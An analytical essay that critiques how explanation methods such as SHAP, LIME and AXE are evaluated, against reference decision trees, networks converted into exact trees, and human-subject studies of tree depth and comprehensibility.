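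In each of ten comparisons on credit and criminal justice data, AXE scored the correct explanations (0.955 to 1.000) above the foils (0.680 to 0.765). PGI failed three times and PGU seven times, a combined failure rate of 50%. This rate understates PGI's errors, because in two of its successes, both on the COMPAS data, PGI scored unrelated features more than ten times as high as the protected feature. These still counted as successes because the test only required the correct explanation to score higher than the foils.

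The result is strong evidence that AXE resists this attack, but the test was easy in one respect: the protected feature alone decided the output, so it predicted the output almost perfectly. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) reports the same experiment with the same figures, so it doesn't provide independent confirmation.

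A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions but may reach them in different ways. The 2026 paper argues that explanations should reveal these differences and that a good metric should reward explanations that do. AXE can't reward them when the models' predictions are identical, because it uses no other information from the models. If one lender's model uses income, another's uses area, and the two agree on every applicant, any given explanation gets the same AXE score for both. In one passage, Rawal and colleagues limit their claim to models that make different predictions.

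AXE avoids several faults of the tree-based metrics. It predicts the model's outputs, so an explanation doesn't score higher for revealing true labels that the model got wrong. It doesn't use a tree, whose depth could depend on the layout of the scores or the splitting rule. It also needs no artificial inputs, which is why the deceptive models didn't affect it.

But AXE ignores much of an attribution method's output. SHAP and LIME gave the flu patient's symptoms different scores but ranked them in the same order, so both would get the same AXE score for that patient. Reversing every sign would not change the AXE score either, even though the explanation would then show sneezing as evidence against flu. A nearest-neighbour classifier, unlike a tree, is also sensitive to units. If income is in dollars and age is in years, income will dominate the search for neighbours unless the researcher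 rescales them.

An explainer can also exploit AXE by choosing features after seeing the model's output. Suppose a model approves half of all applicants using income alone, and three other features each match its decision 70% of the time, with unrelated errors. Naming the same one of these three for everyone would score about 0.70. If the explainer instead names a feature that matches the model's decision for each applicant, it fails only when none of the three match, which happens 2.7% of the time. With enough data and neighbours, the score would then be about 0.97, although the model uses none of the three. The deception test didn't check for this weakness because its foil explanations always named the same feature.

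Correlated features cause problems even when nobody is trying to exploit the metric. For the 100 loan applicants, with enough neighbours to settle each vote, an explanation that always names income and one that always names area both score 0.90. Drawing the features independently would distinguish the two explanations but would also bring back the artificial inputs that the deceptive models were built to exploit.

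## Using a decision tree as the known correct explanation

In the loan example, neither fidelity nor AXE could show whether the model relied on income or on the applicant's area. A reference tree avoids this problem because the model being explained is a decision tree. The researcher works out from the tree's structure which features decided a prediction, then grades SHAP, LIME or a metric against that answer.

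The difficulty lies in working out the correct explanation. Even a tree with two questions supports several answers.

### Several correct answers for one prediction

One example is a model that outputs 1 if $x_1$ or $x_2$ is 1, and 0 if both are 0. The features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the average output is 0.75. The tree tests $x_1$ at the root, stops if it is 1, and otherwise tests $x_2$.

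For the input (0,1), the tree tests both features, so both appear on the path. But a set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the output whatever values the other features take. Here $x_2$ is sufficient by itself, because when it is 1 the output doesn't depend on $x_1$.

SHAP gives another answer. The expected output is 0.5 if we know only that $x_1$ is 0, and 1 as soon as we know that $x_2$ is 1. Averaging over the two orders gives

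$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[(0.5-0.75)+(1-1)\big]=-0.125,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\big[(1-0.75)+(1-0.5)\big]=0.375$$

A researcher could also credit each question with the impurity it removes, weighted by the fraction of cases that reach it. The Gini impurity is 0.375 at the root. The question about $x_1$ lowers it to 0.25, and the question about $x_2$ removes the rest. So $x_1$ gets 1/3 of the credit and $x_2$ gets 2/3. Both values are positive, whereas SHAP gives $x_1$ a negative value.

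The path also depends on which feature is at the root:

| Input | Path with $x_1$ at the root | Path with $x_2$ at the root | Smallest sufficient set | SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1) | $x_1$, $x_2$ | $x_2$ | $x_2$ | −0.125, 0.375 |
| (1,0) | $x_1$ | $x_2$, $x_1$ | $x_1$ | 0.375, −0.125 |
| (1,1) | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Either one | 0.125, 0.125 |
| (0,0) | $x_1$, $x_2$ | $x_2$, $x_1$ | Both | −0.375, −0.375 |

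For (1,1), one tree uses only $x_1$ and the other only $x_2$, although they compute the same function. Splitting first on $x_1$ or $x_2$ lowers the impurity equally, so the algorithm could grow either tree. An explanation method that sees only outputs can't distinguish the trees, so it will lose marks against one of them whenever it returns a single feature.

### Redundant questions on a long path

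The gap between the path and the sufficient set can grow without limit. Suppose a model outputs 1 if any of ten features is 1, and the tree tests them in order. If only the tenth feature is 1, the path includes all ten, although the tenth alone is sufficient. SHAP gives the tenth a score of about 0.10 and each of the others about −0.01. A grader who takes the path as the correct answer and looks only at SHAP's top feature will conclude that SHAP missed nine of the ten features.

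Impurity weights don't fix this. In the same tree, the tenth feature receives just over 50% of the credit, the ninth 25% and the first 0.1%. The first nine features play the same role in the function, so the differences among them come only from the order in which the tree tests them.

There are also several ways to turn impurity into weights. For the two-feature tree and the input (0,1), they give:

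| Rule for dividing the credit | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal credit for each feature on the path | 50% | 50% |
| Gini impurity where the tree asks the question | 43% | 57% |
| Decrease in entropy, weighted by cases | 38% | 62% |
| Decrease in Gini, weighted by cases | 33% | 67% |
| Decrease in Gini, unweighted | 20% | 80% |

Ranking features by how early they appear in the tree would put $x_1$ first, the opposite of the order given by all four impurity rules. Any of these rules may be reasonable, but a researcher who picks one chooses a definition of importance as well as a way of reading the tree.

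### Whether SHAP should score a feature the output doesn't need

SHAP's score of −0.125 for $x_1$ illustrates a common complaint that SHAP attributes importance to features with no impact on the result. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the criticisms of SHAP.

A hand-built regression tree makes the complaint look much worse. If $x_1$ is 1, the tree outputs 1. If $x_1$ is 0, it outputs 2 when $x_2$ is 1 and −2 when $x_2$ is 0. For the input (1,1), the path names only $x_1$, and $x_1$ alone guarantees the output. The average output is 0.5, so SHAP has 0.5 to distribute. Revealing $x_1$ first moves the expected output from 0.5 to 1, and $x_2$ then adds nothing. Revealing $x_2$ first moves it from 0.5 to 1.5, and $x_1$ brings it back down to 1. The SHAP scores are

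$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(0.5-0.5)=0,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0+1)=0.5$$

The feature that settles the output gets nothing, and the other gets everything.

In *Through the looking glass*, Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2023) give the usual defence of SHAP, which is that its scores measure how far each feature moves the prediction away from the average and were not defined as the feature's importance to the model. By that definition the scores above are correct, because a high $x_2$ raises the expected output, and $x_1$ raises or lowers it depending on what we already know.

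The defence shows that SHAP made no calculation error, but a user who reads a score of zero as "this feature didn't matter" can still be misled. A user needs a sufficient set to learn which facts would be enough to guarantee a loan decision, but can use SHAP to learn why an applicant's score is above average. A reference test is therefore fair only if it compares a method's output with the correct answer to the question the method is designed for. For SHAP, that means comparing the software's approximation with exact Shapley values computed from the tree. A perfect match would show that the software computes Shapley values accurately, but not that the user needs Shapley values.

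### Perfect explanations that fail four metrics

*A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* uses the tree to test metrics instead of explanation methods. The researchers trained regression trees on two sets of 52,000 synthetic images, each 128 pixels square. The images contain circles, squares and crosses, on a black background in one set and on photographs of textures in the other. The tree has to predict a number calculated from how many of each shape appear:

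$$\tfrac12\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}c\big)+\tfrac14\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}s\big)+\tfrac16\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}r\big)$$

where $c$, $s$ and $r$ are the numbers of circles, squares and crosses. Each pixel is a feature. To explain a prediction, the researchers marked the pixels on the tree's path as important, weighted them by impurity, and gave every other pixel a score of zero.

They then computed four faithfulness metrics for these explanations on 2,000 images from each set. All four alter parts of the image and watch the tree's output:

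- Region Perturbation alters the image region by region, starting with the most important, and measures how far the output falls.
- Faithfulness Correlation alters groups of pixels and correlates the change in output with the total importance of the altered pixels.
- Faithfulness Estimate does the same for one region at a time.
- Infidelity is the average squared gap between the actual change in output and the change that the scores imply.

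Because they took the explanations from the tree itself, the researchers expected perfect scores.

| Metric | Perfect score | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.787 | 0.298 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.775 | 0.487 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.219 | 0.233 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86,300,000 |

According to the abstract, the best metric was 30% away from its expected value. The detailed results put the distance at 21% on black backgrounds and 51% on textured ones. The researchers conclude that current metrics are not reliable enough for real use. They blame images unlike any in the training data, which a metric creates when it covers part of a picture. Blacking out a patch is less disruptive when the background is already black, which would explain why three of the metrics did worse on textures. (Region Perturbation did slightly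 better.)

The conclusion holds only if the path explanation is the single correct one, and the impurity weights are one choice among several. Infidelity shows the problem most clearly. In symbols it is

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

where $I$ is the alteration and $\phi$ the scores. It can be zero only if the scores are in the same units as the model's output. Impurity weights are not. Multiplying them all by ten would leave both correlation metrics unchanged and alter Infidelity drastically, so its huge values are weak evidence that the metric is broken.

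Even an undisputed explanation can't always score 1. For the input (1,1) in the "$x_1$ or $x_2$" model, setting one feature to 0 leaves the output at 1, and setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. The average fall over the two steps is 0.5 whichever feature is changed first, so no explanation can score above 0.5 on Region Perturbation. Faithfulness Estimate is undefined, because changing either feature alone doesn't affect the output and a correlation needs variation.

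A metric can also give explanations the wrong scores and still put them in the right order. The study scored only explanations assumed to be perfect, so its results don't show whether worse ones would have scored lower. Someone could find out by damaging the tree's explanations in steps, for instance by moving 10%, 20% and then 50% of the weight to pixels that the tree never tests. A metric whose score falls at each step would be useful for ranking even if the score started at 0.79.

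Averaging over many images would make such a ranking more reliable. Faithfulness Correlation had a standard deviation of 0.296 across images with black backgrounds, so a score for one image means little. Over 2,000 images, chance moves the average up or down by only about 0.013. The study gives good reason not to read these metrics as percentages of faithfulness, but its broader claim that they are useless in practice cannot be established without the missing test.

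### SHAP and LIME graded against transparent models

Velmurugan and colleagues graded explanation methods directly. They trained 35 models on 14 tabular datasets, including COMPAS, census incomes and wine ratings. Besides decision trees, they used linear and logistic regression, whose coefficients are easy to read, and naive Bayes, a classifier that treats each feature as separate evidence for a class.

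For a tree, the correct features are those on the path. For a regression model, they are the features with the largest coefficients, and for naive Bayes those whose values differ most in likelihood between the classes. The features that an explanation method picks are those with scores in the top 5% of its range, after averaging five runs. If $x_t$ is the correct set and $x_e$ the set the method picks, then

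$$\text{precision}=\frac{|x_t\cap x_e|}{|x_e|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|x_t\cap x_e|}{|x_t|}$$

Precision is the share of picked features that are correct, and recall is the share of correct features that the method picked. The averages below combine the published results for each kind of model, with equal weight for each dataset:

| Explained model | LIME precision | LIME recall | SHAP precision | SHAP recall |
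|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

SHAP does better than LIME on trees and naive Bayes, but clearly worse on regression. A ranking based only on reference trees would have put SHAP first, which is wrong for regression, an equally simple model. There is little reason, then, to expect such a ranking to hold for a neural network. Velmurugan and colleagues found no single best method, and they likewise warn that a good result on simple models doesn't guarantee one on complicated models.

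Much of SHAP's poor performance on regression comes from using the model's coefficients as the correct answer. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP score is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. Even the feature with the largest coefficient scores zero if its value in that case is average. Velmurugan and colleagues count that as a mistake, though it follows from SHAP's definition. LIME reports coefficients, so their test suits it better. LIME's weakness on naive Bayes is more informative, because they trace it to curved relationships that a straight line can't follow, and LIME would have the same limitation with many neural networks.

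SHAP had an advantage on trees that it wouldn't have with a black box, because the researchers used TreeSHAP, which works through the tree's branches instead of sampling the tree's outputs.

The low recall on trees comes partly from the test, which compares every feature on the path with only the top few scores. If SHAP picked only the one feature that guarantees the output in the model with ten features, it would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1. Velmurugan and colleagues conclude that SHAP and LIME usually leave out relevant features and don't suit settings such as medicine, where all of them may matter. They may be right, but redundant questions on the path would produce the same numbers.

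The test puts ACV, another method in the comparison, at an even greater disadvantage. ACV looks for the smallest set of features that keeps the output the same with high probability, and its average precision on trees was 0.51. For the input (1,1), it could return "$x_2$", which is correct by its own definition, and score zero because the tree happened to split on $x_1$. It is unknown how often this happened, and ACV's poor results on regression suggest that it also made real errors.

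### Networks converted into exact trees

Results on trees may not carry over to neural networks, so Monke and colleagues convert the network itself into a tree. Their algorithm, RENTT, does this exactly for networks built from ReLU neurons, which pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. Once we know which neurons have positive inputs, the network reduces to a linear formula. Each question in the tree checks whether one neuron's input is positive, and each leaf stores the resulting formula.

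A network that computes the absolute value of $x$, for example, can add the outputs of two neurons, one that is on when $x$ is positive and one that is on when it is negative. The tree tests whether $x$ is above zero, and its leaves hold the formulas $y=x$ and $y=-x$. In larger networks, each test combines many features and the trees are too complicated to read, so Monke and colleagues summarise each leaf by two numbers per feature. The feature effect is the feature's weight in the formula, and the feature contribution is that weight multiplied by the feature's value.

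Monke and colleagues call these numbers the ground truth and report that LIME and SHAP diverge from them by 153% to 549% on regression tasks and by up to 10,379% on classification. The conversion is exact, but how to summarise it is again a choice. Suppose a network computes $y=4a+b$, and a case has $a=0.5$, which is also the average value of $a$. RENTT reports a contribution of 2 for $a$ because it measures from zero, while SHAP reports 0 because it measures from the average. Monke and colleagues concede that their comparison may favour one interpretation of importance, and some of the divergence they report comes only from this difference in starting points. For the absolute-value network, SHAP's scores differed from theirs only by a constant 0.5.

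Their test on the function $y=4a+b+0.001c$ has the same flaw. Shapley effects, a method for rating features over a whole dataset, gave the first feature 0.057 and the second 0.0034, and Monke and colleagues count this as a failure to recover the coefficients 4 and 1. But Shapley effects divide up the variance of the output. If the features vary equally, a coefficient four times as large contributes sixteen times the variance. The ratio of the two scores is about 17, which is close to the correct value for what the method measures.

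Two networks can also agree on every possible input and have different "ground truths". Write $[z]_+$ for the output of a ReLU neuron with input $z$. Both of these networks compute "$x_1$ or $x_2$" for inputs of 0 and 1:

$$A=[x_1+x_2]_+-[x_1+x_2-1]_+,\qquad B=[x_1]_++[x_2-x_1]_+$$

For (1,1), both neurons in $A$ are on and the formula reduces to $y=1$, so neither feature contributes. In $B$, only the first neuron is on and the formula is $y=x_1$, so $x_1$ contributes everything. SHAP gives each feature 0.125 in both networks. RENTT correctly describes how each network would respond to values slightly different from 1, but a user whose data contains only zeros and ones has no use for that information.

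Monke and colleagues also used LIME and SHAP to explain both a network and its equivalent tree. The scores should match up to sampling noise, because both methods use only a model's outputs. On most classification tasks the scores differed widely, often by more than 200%. Monke and colleagues conclude that the methods depend on how a model is built, but pruning is a likelier cause. To save memory, RENTT removes branches that no case in the dataset reaches. LIME and SHAP query the model on artificial inputs, which can fall into the missing branches, so the network and the tree may give different outputs on those inputs. Monke and colleagues also mention very small average scores, which would inflate the percentages.

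Over whole datasets, RENTT and two established methods ranked the features in a similar order on five of eight datasets, but they hardly ever agreed on the sizes of the scores. On the largest dataset, which describes forest cover, even the order was partly reversed. RENTT can thus provide a reference for small networks, provided the researcher has decided that weight times value is the right quantity to measure. It is impractical for large networks, since 10,000 hidden neurons already require between 31 and 630 gigabytes of memory.

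### What a SHAP explanation reveals about a deep tree

A reference test grades an explanation by comparing it with a tree that the grader can see, but a user has only the explanation. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask what that user learns about the model.

Suppose the user knows that the model belongs to some class of functions, such as trees of a certain depth, and has seen its output for one input. Call the functions that fit this output $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$, and those that would also receive the same explanation $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$. The explanation is informative if

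$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}})<R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$$

Here $R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best function in a set can match coin-flip labels on $n$ random cases. If the explanation doesn't lower it, the remaining functions can give almost any output on other cases, and the explanation doesn't help the user predict the model.

Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is never informative for trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP scores for an input depend only on the model's overall average and its outputs for cases that share at least one exact feature value with that input. When features are continuous, a random case almost never shares a value with the input. A deep enough tree can therefore put a tiny leaf around each of the $n$ cases and give it any label without changing the SHAP scores.

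If the user knows that the tree has at most $K$ levels, SHAP becomes informative, provided $n$ is large enough. The scores add up to the prediction minus the average, so the user can work out the average. A tree with a limited number of leaves can't fit every set of labels and also have that average. In the "$x_1$ or $x_2$" example, eight functions with outputs of 0 or 1 give 1 for the input (0,1). The scores −0.125 and 0.375 fit only one of them, so a user who knew the set-up could even reconstruct the entire model from one explanation.

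SHAP's precision of 0.99 on the trees of Velmurugan and colleagues is consistent with the theorem, because SHAP can identify features that are on the path without enabling the user to predict what the tree would do with anyone else. The proof also assumes continuous features, whereas many real tables contain categories or whole numbers that thousands of cases share. "Informative" means only that the complexity falls, perhaps by very little. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with shallow reference trees, because SHAP reveals the most about them.

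### Language models that follow a known tree

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) test explanation methods on larger models whose decision rule is still known. They generated random decision trees with one to four levels and trained a small language model (Gemma 2, with two billion parameters) to make the same decisions. A typical task describes a car by ten fields, such as colour and horsepower, and asks whether to buy it. They produced 720 models and kept only those that followed their tree in at least 95% of validation cases.

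Their design avoids part of the problem with paths. Every path in a tree tests the same fields, so the list of relevant fields is the same for every input and doesn't depend on which feature is at the root. But some questions can still be redundant. A tree with two levels and four equally common leaves needs two "yes" leaves and two "no" leaves to balance the labels. In two of the six possible arrangements, the answer to the second question never changes the label. The generator has to exclude these trees to ensure that every named field matters.

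To grade an explanation method, Zhong and colleagues gave a stronger language model ten of the trained model's decisions and the method's scores for each field. The stronger model guessed the rule, and another model applied that guess to the remaining 90 cases. The researchers counted how many decisions the guess predicted correctly. They also measured how well the fields in the guessed rule matched those in the true rule, using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

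Only methods based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input, helped consistently, and the best of these was relevance patching (RelP). The table compares RelP with a baseline that was given the same ten decisions but no scores. It covers models that Zhong and colleagues hadn't trained to explain themselves. The last column shows the F1 for naming all ten fields every time, which is not one of their results.

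| Levels | Accuracy with RelP (%) | Baseline accuracy (%) | F1 with RelP (%) | Baseline F1 (%) | F1 for naming all fields (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.6 | 94.4 | 98.6 | 92.5 | 18.2 |
| 2 | 90.4 | 83.9 | 90.2 | 75.5 | 33.3 |
| 3 | 70.9 | 64.5 | 67.9 | 44.5 | 46.2 |
| 4 | 60.8 | 57.2 | 56.7 | 34.0 | 57.1 |

As trees deepen from two levels to four, RelP's lead in accuracy shrinks from 6.5 points to 3.6, while its lead in F1 grows from 14.7 to 22.7. Zhong and colleagues explain that finding the fields is not enough to predict a tree's decisions. A tree with four levels uses four fields but has 15 tests, each with its own threshold, and 16 leaves. Ten decisions leave at least six leaves without an example, so even someone who knew the right fields would have to guess. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would think that the method stops working on deeper trees.

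The growing lead in F1 also needs some caution. It is large partly because the baseline is so poor, and at four levels, naming every field would score slightly higher than RelP's 56.7%. Zhong and colleagues also tested the scores directly, without asking a language model to guess a rule. They measured how often a field in the tree scored higher than a field outside it, which would happen half the time by chance however many fields the tree uses. The figure was above 79% for RelP and plain gradients, but about 50% for scores based on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into separate features.

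## Checking tree depth against what people understand

Using tree depth to measure complexity is based on the assumption that people find deeper trees harder to use. Experiments partly support this. People take longer to follow a longer path, but they don't always make more mistakes, and they sometimes prefer the larger explanation.

### Deeper trees and higher ratings

Zhang, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI*, tested 57 psychology students at Cardiff University. They told the students that an AI could identify a wine's region almost perfectly from seven attributes, such as alcohol and colour intensity, and asked them to do the same. One group worked without help. The other three, with roughly 15 students each, had a surrogate tree on screen with one, two or three levels. Everyone classified 60 wines with feedback and then 60 without.

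The students with a tree were much more accurate than those without one, but their accuracy was very similar at all three depths. Greater depth mainly slowed them down, with decisions taking about three times as long with three levels as with one.

The students also gave ratings from 1 to 9. Those with deeper trees reported better understanding and more trust in both the AI and the tree. Students with no tree trusted the AI more than students with one- or two-level trees did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that greater depth makes the AI more interpretable.

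Their evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The understanding score averages seven questions, and only two of them ask how well the student understands or can predict the AI. The other five ask whether the tree is helpful, satisfactory, accurate, complete and detailed. A tree with three levels is more detailed than a tree with one, so the higher score partly shows that the students noticed the difference. (Answers to the seven questions were strongly correlated, so the ratings of understanding probably rose too.)

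Deeper surrogates tend to imitate the AI more closely, so the experiment can't separate the effect of depth from that of fidelity. It also can't separate understanding the AI from learning about wine, because the AI was almost always right.

### Longer paths take longer to follow

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues asked 98 questions about trees that sort animals into classes such as mammals and reptiles. The 69 respondents were data-mining researchers, IT staff or students, and 52 of them finished the survey. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves. Respondents classified animals, identified which of an animal's attributes would have to change to change its class, checked statements against the tree, and looked for unusual properties.

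Piltaver and colleagues found that the most important property was question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf a person must reach to answer a question. They compared questions that differed in depth by one step, keeping the number of leaves and the number of branches at each split the same. In the classification task, respondents took significantly longer to answer the deeper question in 13 of 18 comparisons and rated it significantly harder in 16. Accuracy on this task didn't change, perhaps because it was already 97.6%. In the harder tasks, accuracy fell as questions got deeper, but the drop wasn't statistically significant. Extra leaves also slowed people down, except on questions that needed only a short path.

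This is good evidence for using average weighted class depth (AWCD) rather than total depth, at least for people who read the tree. If readers classify cases in the same proportions as they occur in the data, the average question depth equals the AWCD. One of the two new metrics that Piltaver and colleagues propose is also a weighted sum of leaf depths.

Slack, Friedler and colleagues ran a larger experiment in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019). They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of 930 who passed a simple addition check and confirmed that they had tried. Each person worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network by hand. They first computed the model's output for one input, then judged what the output would be after a small change to that input. Slack and colleagues balanced the questions so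 that guessing would be right half the time on each task.

| Model | First output correct (%) | Output after the change correct (%) | Both correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77.1 | 77.3 | 63.9 |
| Logistic regression | 63.7 | 62.3 | 45.7 |
| Neural network | 59.8 | 53.7 | 36.2 |

They also counted the operations a computer performs to run each model. In their example, a tree path of five levels takes 17 operations and a path of ten levels takes 32. That is three operations per level plus two at the end, so a tree's count depends only on the length of the path. As the count rose, people took longer with all three models and made more mistakes with trees. Accuracy showed no clear trend for the other two models, possibly because their counts varied less.

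The study by Slack and colleagues is the clearest evidence that long paths cause errors, but some of the mistakes on long paths may come from having more numbers to keep track of. The researchers used four artificial datasets with two, three or five features, and the operation count rose with the number of features.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, studied sets of if-then rules instead of trees. They made up rules about which food and medicine suit various aliens, so that nobody could answer from experience. They recruited 900 people and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't take long breaks. Of these, 128 completed the experiment on size, in which the rule sets had two, five or ten lines.

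Each extra line added about one second to the response time, so people took eight or nine seconds longer with ten lines than with two. In a separate experiment, each newly defined concept added about six seconds. People also rated ten-line rule sets about 0.4 points harder to use than two-line ones on a five-point scale. None of the changes to the rules significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues had asked people to put accuracy before speed, and they think this made the difficulty show up in response times instead. They had also excluded people who failed the practice questions, who may be the ones longer rules would have confused.

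A model's layout matters as well as its size. Huysmans and colleagues, in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), compared three ways of presenting a classifier. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the participants were business students with no experience of the formats. They classified cases, checked statements and judged whether two classifiers were equivalent, and the researchers recorded accuracy, time and confidence. The results favoured decision tables, which list combinations of conditions in rows or columns and have no depth. A researcher therefore can't use depth to judge whether a tree was the right format.

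### Longer rules can look more convincing

A person can follow an explanation and still not believe it. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) defines one model as more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and as more plausible if people are more likely to accept it.

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested plausibility with nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people. To test the effect of length, they showed participants a short rule and a long one that covered a similar number of cases, and participants rated which was more plausible on a five-point scale. The rules were about poisonous mushrooms, traffic accidents, the quality of life in cities, and film ratings. The researchers chose these subjects because people would understand the rules without being able to tell whether they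 were true.

Participants showed no general preference for shorter rules, and in two of the four subject areas they had a weak preference for longer ones. A rule's content can matter much more than its length. In an earlier study by Paulheim, people found it plausible that a city has a high quality of life if many events take place there. They gave low ratings to a rule about the number of records made in a city and the number of companies based there, though it also predicted well.

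These results show that a metric based on depth can't predict which explanation people will accept. Nobody had to apply the rules, so we can't conclude that longer ones are easier to use.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict disappears once accuracy, time and opinion are separate:

| Study | What increased | Accuracy | Time | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Tree depth, from 1 to 3 levels | Similar | Longer | More favourable |
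| Piltaver and colleagues, classification task | Depth of the leaf needed | No effect | Longer | Harder to use |
| Slack and colleagues, trees only | Operations on the path | Lower | Longer | Not reported |
| Lage and colleagues | Rule set, from 2 to 10 lines | No significant effect | Longer | Harder to use |
| Fürnkranz and colleagues | Conditions in a rule | Not measured | Not measured | No preference, or slightly favourable |

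All four studies that measured time found that larger explanations slow people down. Participants' opinions of larger explanations differ between studies because the researchers asked different questions. Piltaver and colleagues and Lage and colleagues asked how hard the explanation was to use, while Zhang and colleagues mostly asked how good it was. A person can reasonably find an explanation both better and harder to use.

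Trust is an even worse measure of understanding. In a study of medical decision software by Bussone and colleagues (2015), cited by Lage and colleagues, overly detailed explanations increased trust but also led people to rely on the software too much. If the Cardiff students trusted the AI more because the tree looked thorough, a designer could raise trust by adding levels that don't explain anything more.

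The range of tree sizes also matters. Almost anyone can follow three levels, so the extra detail slows people by a few seconds and does little other harm. Zhang and colleagues expect performance to get worse at greater depths, and suggest that understanding may rise with depth at first and then fall. Slack and colleagues did not limit the depth of their trees, which helps explain why they saw more errors.

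Familiarity with the subject can also hide the effect of tree size. Someone who loses their place in a tree about animals can still guess that a creature with feathers is a bird, but they have no such knowledge to guess from in a tree about features called $a$ and $b$. The best measure of size may also depend on the data. Slack and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Lage's group, which used people's responses to choose between trees. The measure that worked best, such as the number of nodes or the average path length, changed from one dataset to another.

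### Automated rankings against a human ranking

The studies above vary the size of an explanation, but a researcher who ranks SHAP against LIME needs to know whether people would rank them in the same order. Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues (2021), in *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods*, made this kind of comparison for methods that score image pixels. They used four methods and a random baseline to explain a classifier's outputs on 300 photographs of food and 950 of animals.

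About 3,200 online workers each saw first only the 5% of pixels that a method had scored highest, then gradually more, until they could name the food or animal. A method did well if people recognised the object early. Grad-CAM, which marks broad regions instead of scattered pixels, came first on both sets of photographs.

Lu and colleagues compared this order with four automated tests. KAE and KAR keep the top-scoring pixels, while ROAE and ROAR remove them. KAE and ROAE show the altered photographs to the existing classifier, while KAR and ROAR retrain the classifier on altered photographs. Lu and colleagues' version of ROAR alters only the training images.

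Lu and colleagues found that ROAE agreed with the workers least of all the tests, and that its correlation with the human ranking was negative when the share of pixels was high. The table below shows rank correlations calculated from the paper's overall rankings, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

| Automated test | Food, with random baseline | Food, without | Animals, with random baseline | Animals, without |
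|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAE | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| KAR | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| ROAR | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| ROAE | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.4 |

The random baseline makes most of the tests look better, because almost any sensible test ranks random scores last. Without it, only four methods remain, and two unrelated rankings of four methods have a correlation of 0.8 or more one time in six. The results for KAE are encouraging, but they don't establish that it can replace people.

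KAE also had an advantage because it gives the classifier the same kind of partial image that the workers saw. The workers' task doesn't test whether they understood the classifier. Lu and colleagues point out that a classifier may recognise an aeroplane by the sky around it. A faithful explanation would then highlight the sky, and workers would struggle to name the object. ROAE's disagreement with the workers therefore doesn't prove that it measures faithfulness badly, but it does show that an automated test can rank explanation methods quite differently from people, even when both use the same scores.

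### Users of SHAP and LIME never see the tree

The findings about depth apply fairly directly to surrogate trees, because users read them, but don't apply to score-trained trees, which users never see.

Someone who uses SHAP on a medical abstract might get a bar chart of the scores for the ten most important words. The chart has ten bars whether the tree grown from thousands of such explanations has five levels or 22. If LIME's chart also has ten bars, the two explanations are the same size, and nothing in the work of Piltaver or Slack suggests that one is easier to follow.

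A person who sees many explanations may gradually learn which words lead the network to which disease. If a shallow tree can separate the diseases using the scores, the pattern may be simple enough for people to learn too, which would support the metric. But people and trees learn differently. A tree can test whether the score for "insulin" is above 0.031 and compare hundreds of other columns just as precisely, which nobody does with a bar chart. Unlike the tree, a person knows what "insulin" means. The tree is also trained to predict the true disease, while the user wants to know what the network will do.

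Even for people who did see the tree, the experiments would be a poor guide to the depths that Ahmed and Alpkoçak report. The questions in Piltaver's survey needed at most seven levels, while the trees grown from 100 medical abstracts had 22. A three-level difference between two very deep trees could matter much less to a reader, or much more, than the difference between one level and four.

It is better to test the explanations that users receive. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) reports such an experiment, with over 2,100 responses. Participants tried to predict a model's output for an input and how that output would change if the input changed. LIME helped with both tasks on tabular data. Neither task involves a tree, so researchers can use them to check a ranking based on tree depth.

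### The smallest useful test with people

The smallest test that could support ranking SHAP above LIME needs three groups of people, one network and one task simple enough for the participants. The 23 diseases are too many for people without medical training, so the researcher might use a table with two classes and a handful of features. The researcher must then grow the trees again on this task, since the depth ranking may differ.

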